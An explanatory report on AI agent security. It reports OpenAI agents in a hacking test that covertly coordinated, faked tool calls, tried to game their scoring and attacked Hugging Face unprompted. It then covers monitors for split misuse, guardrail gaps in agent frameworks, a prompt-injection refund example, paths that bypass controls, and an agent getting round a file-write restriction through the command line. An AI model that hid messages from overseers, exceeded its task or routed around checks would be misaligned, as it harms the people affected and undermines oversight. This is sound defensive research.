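In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Nobody had told them to attack it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the incident for the evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

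OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store. Some found they could leave messages there in folder names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they tried to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

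One agent also came to act as an orchestrator, though nobody had designed it to. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and some recipients passed work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent.

OpenAI had several chances to notice. The table, based on OpenAI's technical report, shows what its staff and security tools found in 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July.

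| Date | What OpenAI found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool detected network scanning, and responders traced it to agents using the message board | On-call staff let the test continue |
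| 5 July | An alert led responders to a takeover of the software store | OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The staff had much the same problem as a model that sees only one part of a divided task. The evidence was spread among several people, and nobody put it together in time.

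OpenAI's systems recorded each agent's actions and written reasoning, but no automated monitor read the reasoning during these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the monitoring system OpenAI was running in August, after it had studied the incident, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The METR and Redwood investigators did not test this claim because safeguards were outside the scope of their investigation.

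The claim is still plausible, because many agents wrote openly that they were attacking a company outside their task. In a deliberately divided attack, each worker may believe it is doing routine engineering, so its reasoning would reveal much less about the attack.

The records were also imperfect. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked tool calls, where the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the cases they found were small tests. Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, and agents sometimes communicated through other channels. Reading what remained took six days and about $400,000 worth of AI use. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

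### Monitoring whole conversations

One defense is for a provider, or the layer that coordinates the agents, to monitor the whole sequence of requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this on about 6,200 artificial transcripts, including some in which a harmful task was divided within one conversation. It measured whether a monitor flagged each harmful conversation and whether the first flag came at the right time, between the agent's first harmful step and the action that completed the goal. The table shows results for divided tasks with Gemma 4 as the monitor, set to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

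| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Passages selected from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helps. The 78% in the first row is surprisingly high for tasks made of innocent-looking parts, probably because many conversations included a step that was harmful by itself. A task split more carefully would be harder to catch.

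Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. That matters little if a flag only prompts a person to take a look, but a system that blocks people automatically would stop them at steps that might be innocent. The monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent had refused to do anything harmful. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations.

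A false-alarm rate of 10% is also far too high for most services, where harmful conversations are rare.

### Monitoring across conversations and accounts

Someone who starts a new conversation for each part avoids this kind of monitor. Isak and Dressman therefore propose keeping a record for each user of what the models have produced, whatever reason the user gave for wanting it. Experts first list the components of each known kind of attack. After each conversation, the system adds any listed components to the user's record, which after *n* conversations is:

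*R = c₁ ∪ c₂ ∪ … ∪ cₙ*

Here *cᵢ* is the set of components from conversation *i*. The system flags the user when *R* contains a large enough share of any one attack's components. If an attack has five components and the threshold is 60%, the system flags anyone who has collected three, however long that took. Harmless conversations in between don't lower this share, though they would lower an average score.

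But a record that never shrinks could also catch honest people. A web developer who builds login pages and writes email software might slowly collect several components of a phishing kit. The system also can't recognise attacks the experts didn't list, and it assumes the attacker uses one account.

Brown and colleagues designed a monitor for attacks spread over many accounts. An ordinary monitor scores how suspicious each request is, and the system then groups the request with similar ones from other users. If a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model examines them together. This design avoids comparing every new request with all earlier ones and adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

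In tests, an ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed in one conversation but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts. The new system caught spread-out attacks about 30% earlier. Its advantage shrank as the researchers added harmless traffic, up to 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Attacks are probably much rarer than that on a large provider's service, so the advantage there could be smaller still. Both monitors used GPT-4.1-mini, an old and small model, so a stronger model might do better.

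### When the parts go to different companies

All these monitors depend on one organisation seeing enough of the parts. If an orchestrator sends some parts to Anthropic, some to OpenAI and some to a model on the attacker's own computer, no provider has the full sequence. Isak and Dressman did not test an attacker who chooses the most permissive model for each part, and they note that this might work better than the attack they measured.

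An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is the hardest part to monitor. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the developers of such models can't monitor how people use them or trace misuse to its source. In the arrangement that Jones and colleagues described, the attacker gives the openly harmful part of the task to an open-weight model, and the commercial provider sees only the innocent part. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on harmless answers from a safeguarded model can improve the open model's harmful abilities, so the two don't have to be used together at the time of the attack.

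A gateway or third-party API router that carries traffic to several providers could see more of the sequence than any one provider, but an attacker can avoid it by connecting to each provider directly. Providers can also share what they find, as Anthropic did with authorities and industry partners after the espionage campaign, though by then the group had already broken into some of its targets.

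A provider acting alone can still restrict the parts of a task that are dangerous whatever their purpose. Fable 5's original biology classifier worked roughly this way. This makes splitting a task less useful when the hard part belongs to a recognisable field such as virology. It does little when the hard part is ordinary programming, and it also restricts legitimate users, as happened to biologists using Fable.

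## Where do agent frameworks run their guardrails?

A company that builds agents can add its own checks, usually through an agent framework, instead of relying on a model provider's monitoring. The main frameworks let developers put a check at almost every step but switch on very few by default. Critics' claim that nobody guards the orchestration layer is therefore mostly true of the default settings, though not of what the frameworks can do.

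### The limits of OpenAI's guardrails

The Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, has three kinds of guardrail, and each covers only part of a run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the company's current guide, which has no date, gives these rules:

- Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain.
- Output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final answer.
- Tool guardrails run only on the function tools to which the developer attaches them.

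Function tools run the developer's own code, such as a program that looks up an order or pays a refund.

The developer writes the guardrail, a short function that might search for a pattern or use a small model to check for problems. When an input or output guardrail finds a problem, the run stops with an error. A tool guardrail can also stop the run, or it can block a single call or withhold the tool's result and send the agent a message instead.

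OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the undated documentation for the JavaScript version of the SDK, explains that input guardrails run only for the first agent because they are meant for users' messages. A developer might put a strict input guardrail on the refund agent because that agent can spend money, but the guardrail won't run when a customer arrives by handoff. If the application then sends the customer's next message straight to the refund agent, that agent becomes the first in the chain, so its guardrail runs and the triage agent's does not.

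### Testing the guardrails on a refund

Suppose the double charge in the shop example was for a $40 order. After the handoff, the refund agent fetches an email about the order that contains planted text, then calls the payment tool to request a $400 refund.

The shop has an input guardrail on the triage agent and an output guardrail on the refund agent. The last column of the table shows what changes when the developer adds a payment-tool guardrail that compares each refund with the original charge.

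| Text or action | Agent-level guardrails only | With a guardrail on the payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Triage agent's input guardrail | Triage agent's input guardrail |
| Handoff to the refund agent | No check | No check |
| Email that the refund agent reads | No check | No check |
| Call to the payment tool | No check | Tool guardrail, before the payment |
| Payment system's response | No check | Tool guardrail, if it also checks results |
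| Reply to the customer | Refund agent's output guardrail | Refund agent's output guardrail |

The agent-level guardrails check the customer's message and the final reply, but nothing in between. The customer's message is harmless, so it passes. The output guardrail runs after the $400 payment, too late to prevent it, and can at most block the reply that tells her about it.

The tool guardrail blocks the payment even though nothing has checked the email, because it only has to compare two numbers, not recognise planted text. But it would not stop a $40 refund that the shop doesn't owe unless it also checked the shop's records for the second charge.

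Developers can also check the email by attaching a guardrail to the tool that fetches it, but only if that is a function tool. These guardrails don't run on tools that OpenAI hosts or on some built-in tools, such as the command line.

Using a manager agent instead of a handoff leaves the same gap, because the manager's own guardrails check only the customer's message and the final reply. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect rather than rely on agent-level guardrails alone.

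### Guardrails that finish too late

Even a guardrail in the right place can trip after the agent has started work. By default, OpenAI's SDK starts an input guardrail and the agent at the same time, so that the customer doesn't have to wait for the check. OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools when the guardrail trips. Its sample code overrides the default with a blocking guardrail, which finishes before the model starts.

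Let *g* be the time the guardrail takes and *t* the time the agent needs to produce its first tool call. The table uses invented values: *g* = 2 seconds and *t* = 1.5 seconds.

| Arrangement | When the tool starts | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | *t* | 1.5 seconds |
| Blocking | *g* + *t* | 3.5 seconds |
| Parallel, but tools wait for the guardrail | The larger of *g* and *t* | 2 seconds |

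In parallel mode, a single agent with a payment tool could pay a refund half a second before the guardrail triggers. The run would then stop with an error, but the customer would keep the money, and the developer would have to find out which tools had already run.

The shop's chain of agents is less exposed. The payment comes after three model steps (the handoff, the request for the email and the payment call), which take about 4.5 seconds if each takes 1.5. A 2-second guardrail would normally finish before then, but if its model is overloaded, the payment could go through first. The risk is greater for single agents, which OpenAI recommends as the starting point for most developers.

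The arrangement in the last row isn't one of the SDK's two modes. It would remove the risk to tools and add only half a second of delay, though the company would still pay for some model use on requests it later blocks. None of the three arrangements would help with the planted email, because the input guardrail never reads it.

Human approval solves the placement and timing problems for risky tools. When an agent calls a tool that the developer has marked as needing approval, the SDK pauses the run before executing the tool and returns a saved state, from which the run can resume hours later. Because the requirement belongs to the tool, it still applies after a handoff or when a manager calls a worker. Approval can also come from a written policy, so the shop could automatically approve refunds up to the original charge and send only larger ones to its staff.

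OpenAI also has a separate library of ready-made guardrails. Its prompt injection check runs before and after each tool call and tests whether the action fits what the user wanted. If the check finds a problem, by default it blocks the call but lets the agent continue and explain. This is better for a user whose honest request set off a false alarm. The developer can choose to stop the run instead, which is safer if the agent may still be acting on planted text.

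### How the other frameworks compare

The table compares five frameworks by where a developer can add checks and what happens if the developer adds none. In every case, the model's own safety training still applies.

| Framework | Version or date | Where checks can run | With nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Undated | First agent's input, last agent's output, function tools | No guardrails |
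| LangChain, with LangGraph | 1.3 | Start and end of a run, every model call, every tool call | No guardrails |
| Google Agent Development Kit | Plugins need Python version 1.7.0 | Every agent, model call and tool call | Gemini's fixed content filters only |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Undated | Every agent run, tool call and model request | Tools run without approval |
| AG2 | 0.9.6 | Each agent's input and output | No guardrails |

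Google's framework makes it easiest to cover a whole system at once. A developer can attach a check, called a callback, to one agent. Google's *Plugins* describes a broader check, called a plugin, that the developer registers once. It applies to every agent, model call and tool under the same runner, the program that runs the agents. In the shop, one plugin could check the email and the payment call, and would cover any agent the developer added later. Google recommends plugins over callbacks for security rules.

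In Python, plugins run in the order the developer lists them. The first to return a result of its own stops the later plugins and the agent's own callbacks from running. A plugin that rewrites a model's answer could therefore prevent a security plugin later in the list from checking it.

Google supplies some plugins, but the developer has to register them. One, called Tool Call Integrity, signs each tool call that the framework stores and runs the tool only if the signature still matches. This can reveal changes to a stored call, but probably not changes made by a third-party API router, because the framework can't sign a call until it arrives. Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents* describes another plugin, which uses a small Gemini model to check users' messages, the agent's replies, and the inputs and results of tools, so it would check the shop's email.

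According to the same page, Gemini's adjustable filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content are off by default. Fixed filters block child sexual abuse material and personal information, but neither kind of filter would block a $400 refund.

LangChain's hooks are almost as broad, but the defaults of its ready-made checks are narrow. LangChain's *Guardrails* describes a check that finds personal information, such as card numbers and email addresses, and can remove it, mask it or stop the run. By default, it covers only users' messages, not the model's answers or tool results. The check therefore hides a card number from the model if the customer types it into the chat, but if the number is in the email that the refund agent fetches, the model reads it in full unless the developer has changed the setting.

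LangChain's approval feature applies to individual tools, as OpenAI's does. The agent pauses before a sensitive call, and LangGraph, LangChain's companion library for controlling the order of an agent's steps, saves the agent's state until someone decides. Developers can also install an NVIDIA add-on, which *Agent Middleware* describes as running checks before and after every model call, including those between tool calls. In the refund example, one check would run before the model reads the email, and another after the model requests the payment but before the tool runs.

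In AG2, a community offshoot of Microsoft's AutoGen framework, each agent has its own input and output guardrails. AG2's *Guardrails* describes two kinds, one that searches for a pattern and one that uses a language model. Both check messages to an agent regardless of when it joins the conversation, so a guardrail on a refund agent would still work after a handoff, unlike in OpenAI's SDK.

When an AG2 guardrail finds a match, it passes control to another agent, such as one for compliance, rather than simply blocking the message. The guardrail therefore also acts as a router, and the agent that receives suspicious text should have few powerful tools. One of AG2's examples sends any message containing a digit to a security agent, so a shop using that rule would divert nearly every customer who quotes an order number.

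### Keeping track of what an agent has read

Microsoft says its agent framework and the developers who use it share responsibility for security. It tells developers to treat the arguments a model chooses for a tool like text a stranger typed into a website. The framework lets developers intercept a run around the agent, around each tool call and around each request to the model, but they have to set up these interceptions themselves.

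In May 2026, Microsoft added a more ambitious option called FIDES, which Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes. It doesn't try to recognise an attack. Instead, it labels everything the agent reads as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or, at the most sensitive level, tied to a user's identity. The labels of all the items combine as follows:

*The context is untrusted if any item in it is untrusted.*

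*The context is as confidential as its most confidential item.*

Each tool has rules about what data it can accept. Before running a tool, the framework checks these rules against the labels of everything the agent has read so far. For example, it blocks tools that can't accept untrusted content once the agent has read a stranger's email, and tools that post in public once the agent has read a private file.

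In the shop, the developer would label emails as untrusted and set the payment tool to refuse untrusted content. This would stop the $400 refund regardless of how the planted text was worded, but it would also stop every honest refund that depends on an email. Microsoft lets developers turn the block into a request for approval, but then the shop's staff would have to review all those refunds. Comparing the refund with the original charge suits the shop better. FIDES is more useful for an agent that often reads outsiders' text but rarely needs to act on it, such as one that sorts bug reports and can also change files.

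Once a developer turns FIDES on, it also hides untrusted text from the main model by default. The main model receives only a reference to the text, and a second model with no tools reads and summarises it. This division of labour is close to CaMeL's and has similar drawbacks, because the main model works from summaries and the company pays for a second model.

Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature in version 1.3.0 of the Python package, and developers have to turn it on. They also have to label each source of data, because FIDES treats anything without a label as trusted and public. If they forget to label the email tool, FIDES lets the payment through. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled sources should count as untrusted instead.

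An add-on that Microsoft (2026) presented the same month uses fixed rules to check every tool call and every message between agents against the developer's policy before anything runs. It is one of the few options that check what one agent tells another, which OpenAI's guardrails don't do. Microsoft puts the delay at less than a millisecond. Microsoft's handoffs and its other ways of combining agents became stable features in July.

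### What developers do in practice

The evidence on how developers use these options is weak. In *Agentic AI Frameworks*, Derouiche, Brahmi and Mazeni (2025) compared the frameworks as of August 2025 and judged AutoGen, LangGraph, Agno and OpenAI's SDK to have the strongest built-in support for guardrails. CrewAI, MetaGPT and Google's framework had partial support. LlamaIndex and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel checked only certain stages, and SmolAgents had no built-in support.

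The ranking is out of date. Google's plugins can now cover every step, unlike OpenAI's guardrails, and Microsoft's Agent Framework has succeeded both AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. The ranking also didn't measure security. Derouiche and colleagues credited AutoGen for validating outputs and retrying after errors, which mainly helps an agent finish its work. In Triedman and colleagues' tests, planted web pages took over AutoGen systems more often, on average, than CrewAI or MetaGPT systems.

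They concluded more broadly that most frameworks need outside code or manual setup for reliable protection. That is still true in 2026 for all five frameworks in the table.

CrewAI is harder to assess because the evidence is from 2025. It has the "partial" rating, and *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its task templates don't validate parameters. A developer would therefore have to write the code that rejects an impossible refund. The study's data end in July 2025, so CrewAI may have changed this since.

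Wang and colleagues studied 1,575 open-source agent projects and 8,710 discussions among their developers. They grouped the developers' problems into faulty logic, tools, performance and incompatible versions. None of these four groups is about safety, nor are any of the five qualities they used to compare frameworks.

The study is weak evidence that developers don't care about safety. GPT-4 wrote the summaries that the categories are based on, and people often report security flaws privately rather than in public discussions. Developers also have little to discuss when a guardrail is missing, because its absence causes no error until someone exploits it. The study covers only open-source projects, and a bank's internal system may have much stricter checks.

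Some of the ordinary problems in the study affect safety. In about 8% of cases, agents called tools or each other in a loop until they reached a fixed limit. Developers also complained about a coding tool that kept credentials in a settings file and copied that file to the cloud. Incompatible versions accounted for nearly a quarter of the problems. One major AutoGen update departed from the framework's earlier design, so developers would probably have had to rewrite any guardrails they had written for the old version.

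Wang and colleagues also report that 96% of the most popular quarter of projects combined two or more frameworks. If so, many developers may have guardrails in one framework that don't cover the agents and tools another one runs. But the figure is hard to reconcile with the study's other data. It implies that about 378 projects used at least two frameworks each, or at least 756 uses in total, while the study's counts for its ten main frameworks add up to 199 across all 1,575 projects. The researchers may have counted other software as frameworks too.

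Microsoft claims that most agents in production rely on either a warning in the model's instructions or a homemade list of permitted actions, but gives no data. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, use a refund agent to explain why a warning is a poor substitute for a guardrail. An instruction never to refund more than the order total is only text that the model reads, so planted text can compete with it, and a new version of the model may follow it less strictly. They recommend enforcing the limit in code outside the model. Their demonstration hard-codes the total of a single $149 order, so a real shop would have to look up each order's total.

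They also recommend testing guardrails automatically whenever the instructions or the model change. The first example in OpenAI's JavaScript documentation shows why. It is a customer-support guardrail meant to block requests for help with mathematics homework, but its condition is reversed, so the code as printed lets those requests through and blocks all others. A test with one homework question and one ordinary question would reveal the mistake.

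Larger organisations can manage guardrails centrally instead of leaving the work to each team. OpenAI's guide *Building Governed AI Agents* (February 2026) uses version 0.9.1 of the Python SDK to build an assistant for an investment firm, with a triage agent and several specialists. The firm keeps its guardrails in a single package for every team to install, and a team that forgets to install it has no protection. The firm also measures how many attacks the guardrails catch and how often they raise false alarms.

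### Should frameworks have safer defaults?

Framework makers have a reasonable case for leaving placement to developers. Microsoft sets no limits on the length or number of requests because it can't know what is normal for each application. OpenAI attaches guardrails to individual agents because different agents often need different ones. The most useful check in the refund example compares a payment with an order, and no framework could supply that without knowing how the shop stores its orders. A general filter for harmful content would not flag the $400 refund, but having one might lead the developer to think the agent was safe.

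Checks also have drawbacks, such as the false alarms from Paul and Nandy's filter, and the developer can best judge whether a check is worthwhile. An agent that only answers questions about opening hours may not need such a filter.

The case for safer defaults is that developers forget things or, like many ServiceNow administrators, never learn about them. A forgotten guardrail also looks the same as one that has found nothing. A developer who reads only the start of OpenAI's documentation could easily think an input guardrail protects every agent in the chain.

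Several safer defaults would require no knowledge of the application. A framework could make tools wait until the input guardrail has finished. It could treat tool results as untrusted unless the developer says otherwise, as Microsoft has suggested. It could also refuse to run a tool until the developer has declared whether it changes anything, and require approval for tools that do.

These defaults could backfire if they are too strict. If a new project requires approval at every step, the developer may switch the feature off for good, or users may start to approve everything out of habit. Requiring a declaration for each tool seems the least risky of the three. It takes a developer a few seconds per tool, adds no delay for customers and would have drawn attention to the shop's payment tool before the agent ran.

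## Which of an agent's actions do deployed controls check?

A guardrail on the shop's payment tool stops the $400 refund only if the agent uses that tool. If the agent runs a command that contacts the payment company directly, the guardrail never runs. Every control can check only the actions that pass through the point where the developer placed it.

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, present a tool that measures how much a control misses. It makes an agent system perform a fixed set of actions, then compares the control's own log with the operating system's record of what happened. The second record is necessary because a control can't log an action that never reached it. Each action has one of three outcomes:

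- **Checked:** the action reached the control, which allowed or denied it.
- **Bypassed:** the action took effect without reaching the control.
- **Prevented:** something other than the control's policy blocked the action, such as a network filter that stops all direct connections.

When a control reports a denial, guardscope confirms that the operating system recorded no effect. It also starts each run with an action that the control must refuse, because actions taken while the control was still loading could otherwise appear to bypass it.

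### Fifteen paths for an action

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths an agent's action can take, grouped into nine families. Several involve a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to agents, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

| Family | Paths |
|---|---|
| Inside the harness | A tool that only computes something in memory; a tool that opens files or connections itself |
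| Started programs | A command that finishes before the agent moves on; a command that keeps running afterwards |
| Network | A direct connection to an outside address; a connection to a local helper program, which may pass the request on |
| Remote tools | A call to a tool server over the web |
| Local tools | A call to a tool server through its standard input and output; the same call through another local channel |
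| Nested tools | A tool that itself calls a tool server |
| Delegation | A task given to another agent |
| Deferred work | A job left with a scheduler to run later |
| No ordinary tool call | The harness acting directly on the model's text; a request to a tool server for something other than a tool, such as a document; a request from a tool server back to the harness |

Some of these paths differ in timing. A check on a short command covers everything the command does, but a command that keeps running can do new things later without another check. The researchers compiled the list from existing harnesses with the help of two AI models, so it may not be complete.

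### Eight places for a control

They then worked out on paper what a control could check from each of eight placements, including no control. The table shows how many paths had each outcome.

| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on the setup | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with direct connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
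| The same, with local tools also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A basic gateway checks only calls to remote tool servers. An operator can extend its coverage by sending local tool calls through it and blocking other connections. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for running agents on shared servers, puts a gateway between agents and all their tool servers, and between the agents themselves. It also restricts outgoing traffic.

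Harness permissions check actions before the harness carries them out, including commands and local tool calls that never reach a gateway. A policy engine in the agent's process covers the same five paths but can apply more detailed rules to a call's arguments.

The kernel is the core of the operating system, which programs must use to open files, start other programs or reach the network. A control there could check 13 paths, but with much less information about each action. A gateway can read a refund's order number and amount, while a kernel control can detect only that a program connected to a certain address, so it can't distinguish a $40 refund from a $400 one. It also records the activity of unrelated programs on the same machine.

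Five paths bypass every placement below the kernel:

- tools that open files or connections themselves
- connections to local helper programs
- commands that keep running
- scheduled jobs
- requests from a tool server back to the harness

The first of these is open to question. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file-editing tools as an example, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that Claude Code asks users before it modifies files when manual approval is on. Harness permissions can therefore cover file edits made through ordinary tool calls. The analysis fits better when a tool's code does something that isn't stated in the tool call.

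Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining placements below the kernel gives an operator more detail about each action but no wider coverage. This is true of those five paths but not in general, because harness permissions combined with a block on direct connections, which isn't one of the eight placements, would check five paths and prevent a sixth.

### What the runs found

The researchers tested the analysis by setting up all eight placements with a harness called Pi. The gateway was part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Each run replayed the same 15 actions without a live model. Seven were calls to remote or local tool servers, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, connected directly to the network or accessed credentials.

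The basic gateway checked only the remote tool calls. Blocking direct connections prevented two more actions, and sending local tools through the gateway let it check the local tool calls too. Harness permissions and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked in every run.

Those eight actions don't show that a typical agent's commands go unchecked, because the test didn't include an ordinary command that the agent requests through a tool. The harness itself seems to have started the test programs, which is one of the five paths that no placement below the kernel covers. The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come only from the analysis on paper.

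For the kernel placement, Toyoda and colleagues used ActPlane, a research tool that lets agents write rules for the kernel to enforce. It checked seven actions, stopped one of them, and missed eight. It missed all seven tool calls because none of its monitoring points covered them, and it missed one network message of a type it doesn't monitor. The kernel's potential coverage of 13 paths is therefore an upper limit, and a real product may fall well short of it.

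ActPlane checked seven of the eight actions that harness permissions and a gateway had missed. Together, the three controls would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, and a block on direct connections would have prevented the last one. The researchers recommend combining layers but didn't test this combination. The combination may also be hard to install, since ActPlane loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions they tried.

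Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared *ActPlane*, a kernel control, with three checks on tool calls. They took 38 rules from real coding projects, such as "run the tests before committing", and created 114 violations. ActPlane detected 77% of them, while the tool-call checks detected between 34% and 40%. Most of the difference came from violations inside a script or behind a harmless-looking command. ActPlane also wrongly intervened in 18 of 76 runs that followed the rules, mostly because a model had translated a written rule too broadly. The tool-call checks each wrongly intervened in 24 to 28 of those runs.

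### Where most products sit

Toyoda and colleagues also classified existing products and research systems by where their controls sit. Gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only system they counted as a kernel control. LiteLLM's gateway, for example, covers only remote tools unless the operator also connects local ones to it. Most of the classifications rely on documentation rather than tests, and the counts don't measure how many companies use each system.

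The survey probably makes coding agents look less protected than they are, because the harness placement in guardscope leaves out sandboxes, which restrict the files and network addresses a program can reach. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-0 by Default* that Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses a kernel sandbox in its default mode. Such a sandbox can block actions that the agent's permission rules never check.

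But Li and colleagues also found that a restriction on one of an agent's tools could fail to cover another. They tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, all running the same OpenAI model. With approvals turned off, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused to write outside the project folder, but its command-line tool allowed it. In all five runs with the live model, the agent wrote the file through the command line, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

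### When one agent gives work to another

Delegation is one of the paths whose coverage depends on the setup. Below the kernel, a control covers the actions of a sub-agent (the usual term for a worker agent in coding products) only if the sub-agent shares the first agent's route for tool calls or inherits that agent's controls. A developer could put strict permissions on the orchestrator and still leave a separately configured sub-agent unchecked. The guardscope runs didn't include delegation.

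Li and colleagues found that in all 45 runs across three coding agents, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could. Delegation therefore didn't let the agents escape this restriction, but it didn't reduce their authority either. If a user turns off approvals for the main agent, a sub-agent with a much smaller job may also run without them.

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes similar rules for Claude Code. Built-in sub-agents inherit the main conversation's permission rules. Developers can give their own sub-agents different permission settings, but Claude Code ignores these settings in sub-agents that come from a plugin, an installable add-on. Otherwise, a plugin could add an agent with looser controls than the user had chosen. Anthropic also warns that when the main conversation runs without permission checks, all its sub-agents do too.

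Other designs narrow authority when an agent delegates work to a sub-agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, reports that sub-agents in OpenCode inherit only the parent's prohibitions. In ActPlane, a sub-agent inherits every rule that applies to its parent and can add stricter ones but can't remove any.

A sub-agent's checker can't determine from inherited permissions what the user originally wanted. In the earlier example, an employee asked the triage agent to summarise refund claims, and planted text led it to order a refund. The order looks legitimate to a checker that reads only the refund agent's conversation. Anthropic therefore checks both ends of a delegation in auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a classifier replaces most requests for the user's approval. The first check takes place before the sub-agent starts, when the task can still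 be compared with the user's own words, and it can refuse the delegation. The second reviews everything the sub-agent did, in case something the sub-agent read took control of it. If the second check finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results but still returns them.

Delegation to another company's computer is harder to cover. The guardscope table lists delegation as checked at the kernel, but a kernel control on the shop's machine could observe only the connection to the other company. Checking what the remote agent did next would require controls on the other company's computer.

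*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the risk that sub-agents keep running without oversight after an operator terminates their supervisor. Li and colleagues found a related fault in Claude Code, whose command for stopping a background task reported success while the program kept running.

### Checked does not mean judged correctly

An action counts as checked in guardscope even if the control made the wrong decision or a broad rule lets almost everything through. A harness could therefore check every command from a user with such a rule and stop hardly any. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands without asking, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad.

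Such broad rules do not apply in auto mode. Its classifier reviews commands, web requests, outside tools and new sub-agents, but not file reads or edits inside the project. In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

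People can be much worse than auto mode at catching dangerous commands. In a later study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the usual approval requests. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, so large a gap suggests that a person's approval is often a weak check when requests are frequent.

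Even a careful reviewer can misjudge a command by reading only its text. The same routine command to delete temporary files and rebuild a program might delete only those files in one project but all the source code in another, because each project's files define what the command does.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CAPER, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace. A model then reviews a report of the command's effects, and CAPER either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. The researchers tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Inside Claude Code, replacing auto mode's classifier with CAPER cut the share of tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, the share fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

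The first set of tasks favours CAPER because the researchers built those tasks around hidden harm. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the 62.7% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 89%. CAPER suits local files much better than payments, because the shop couldn't try out a real refund and then take the money back.

### Testing guardrails on ordinary work

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much checks on tool calls improve agents' everyday work. Its benchmark has 580 tasks in areas such as customer service, email and finance. In 182 of them, a tool returns something difficult, such as an error, incomplete data, several possible matches or planted instructions. A run succeeds only if the agent makes the right tool calls and gives a correct final answer.

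The researchers ran six models on three agent frameworks: LangChain, LlamaIndex and a platform from Vectara, the company where most of them work. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 on Vectara's platform, averaged 74.8 out of 100. Changing the framework moved a model's average by less than four points. Many failures were omissions, such as creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. Missing tool calls made up 46% to 48% of Claude Opus 4.5's failures and about 57% of GPT-5.2 Pro's.

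The researchers then added three guardrails to LlamaIndex, which review each proposed tool call before it runs:

- Argument validation checks that the call has the right format and includes the necessary information.
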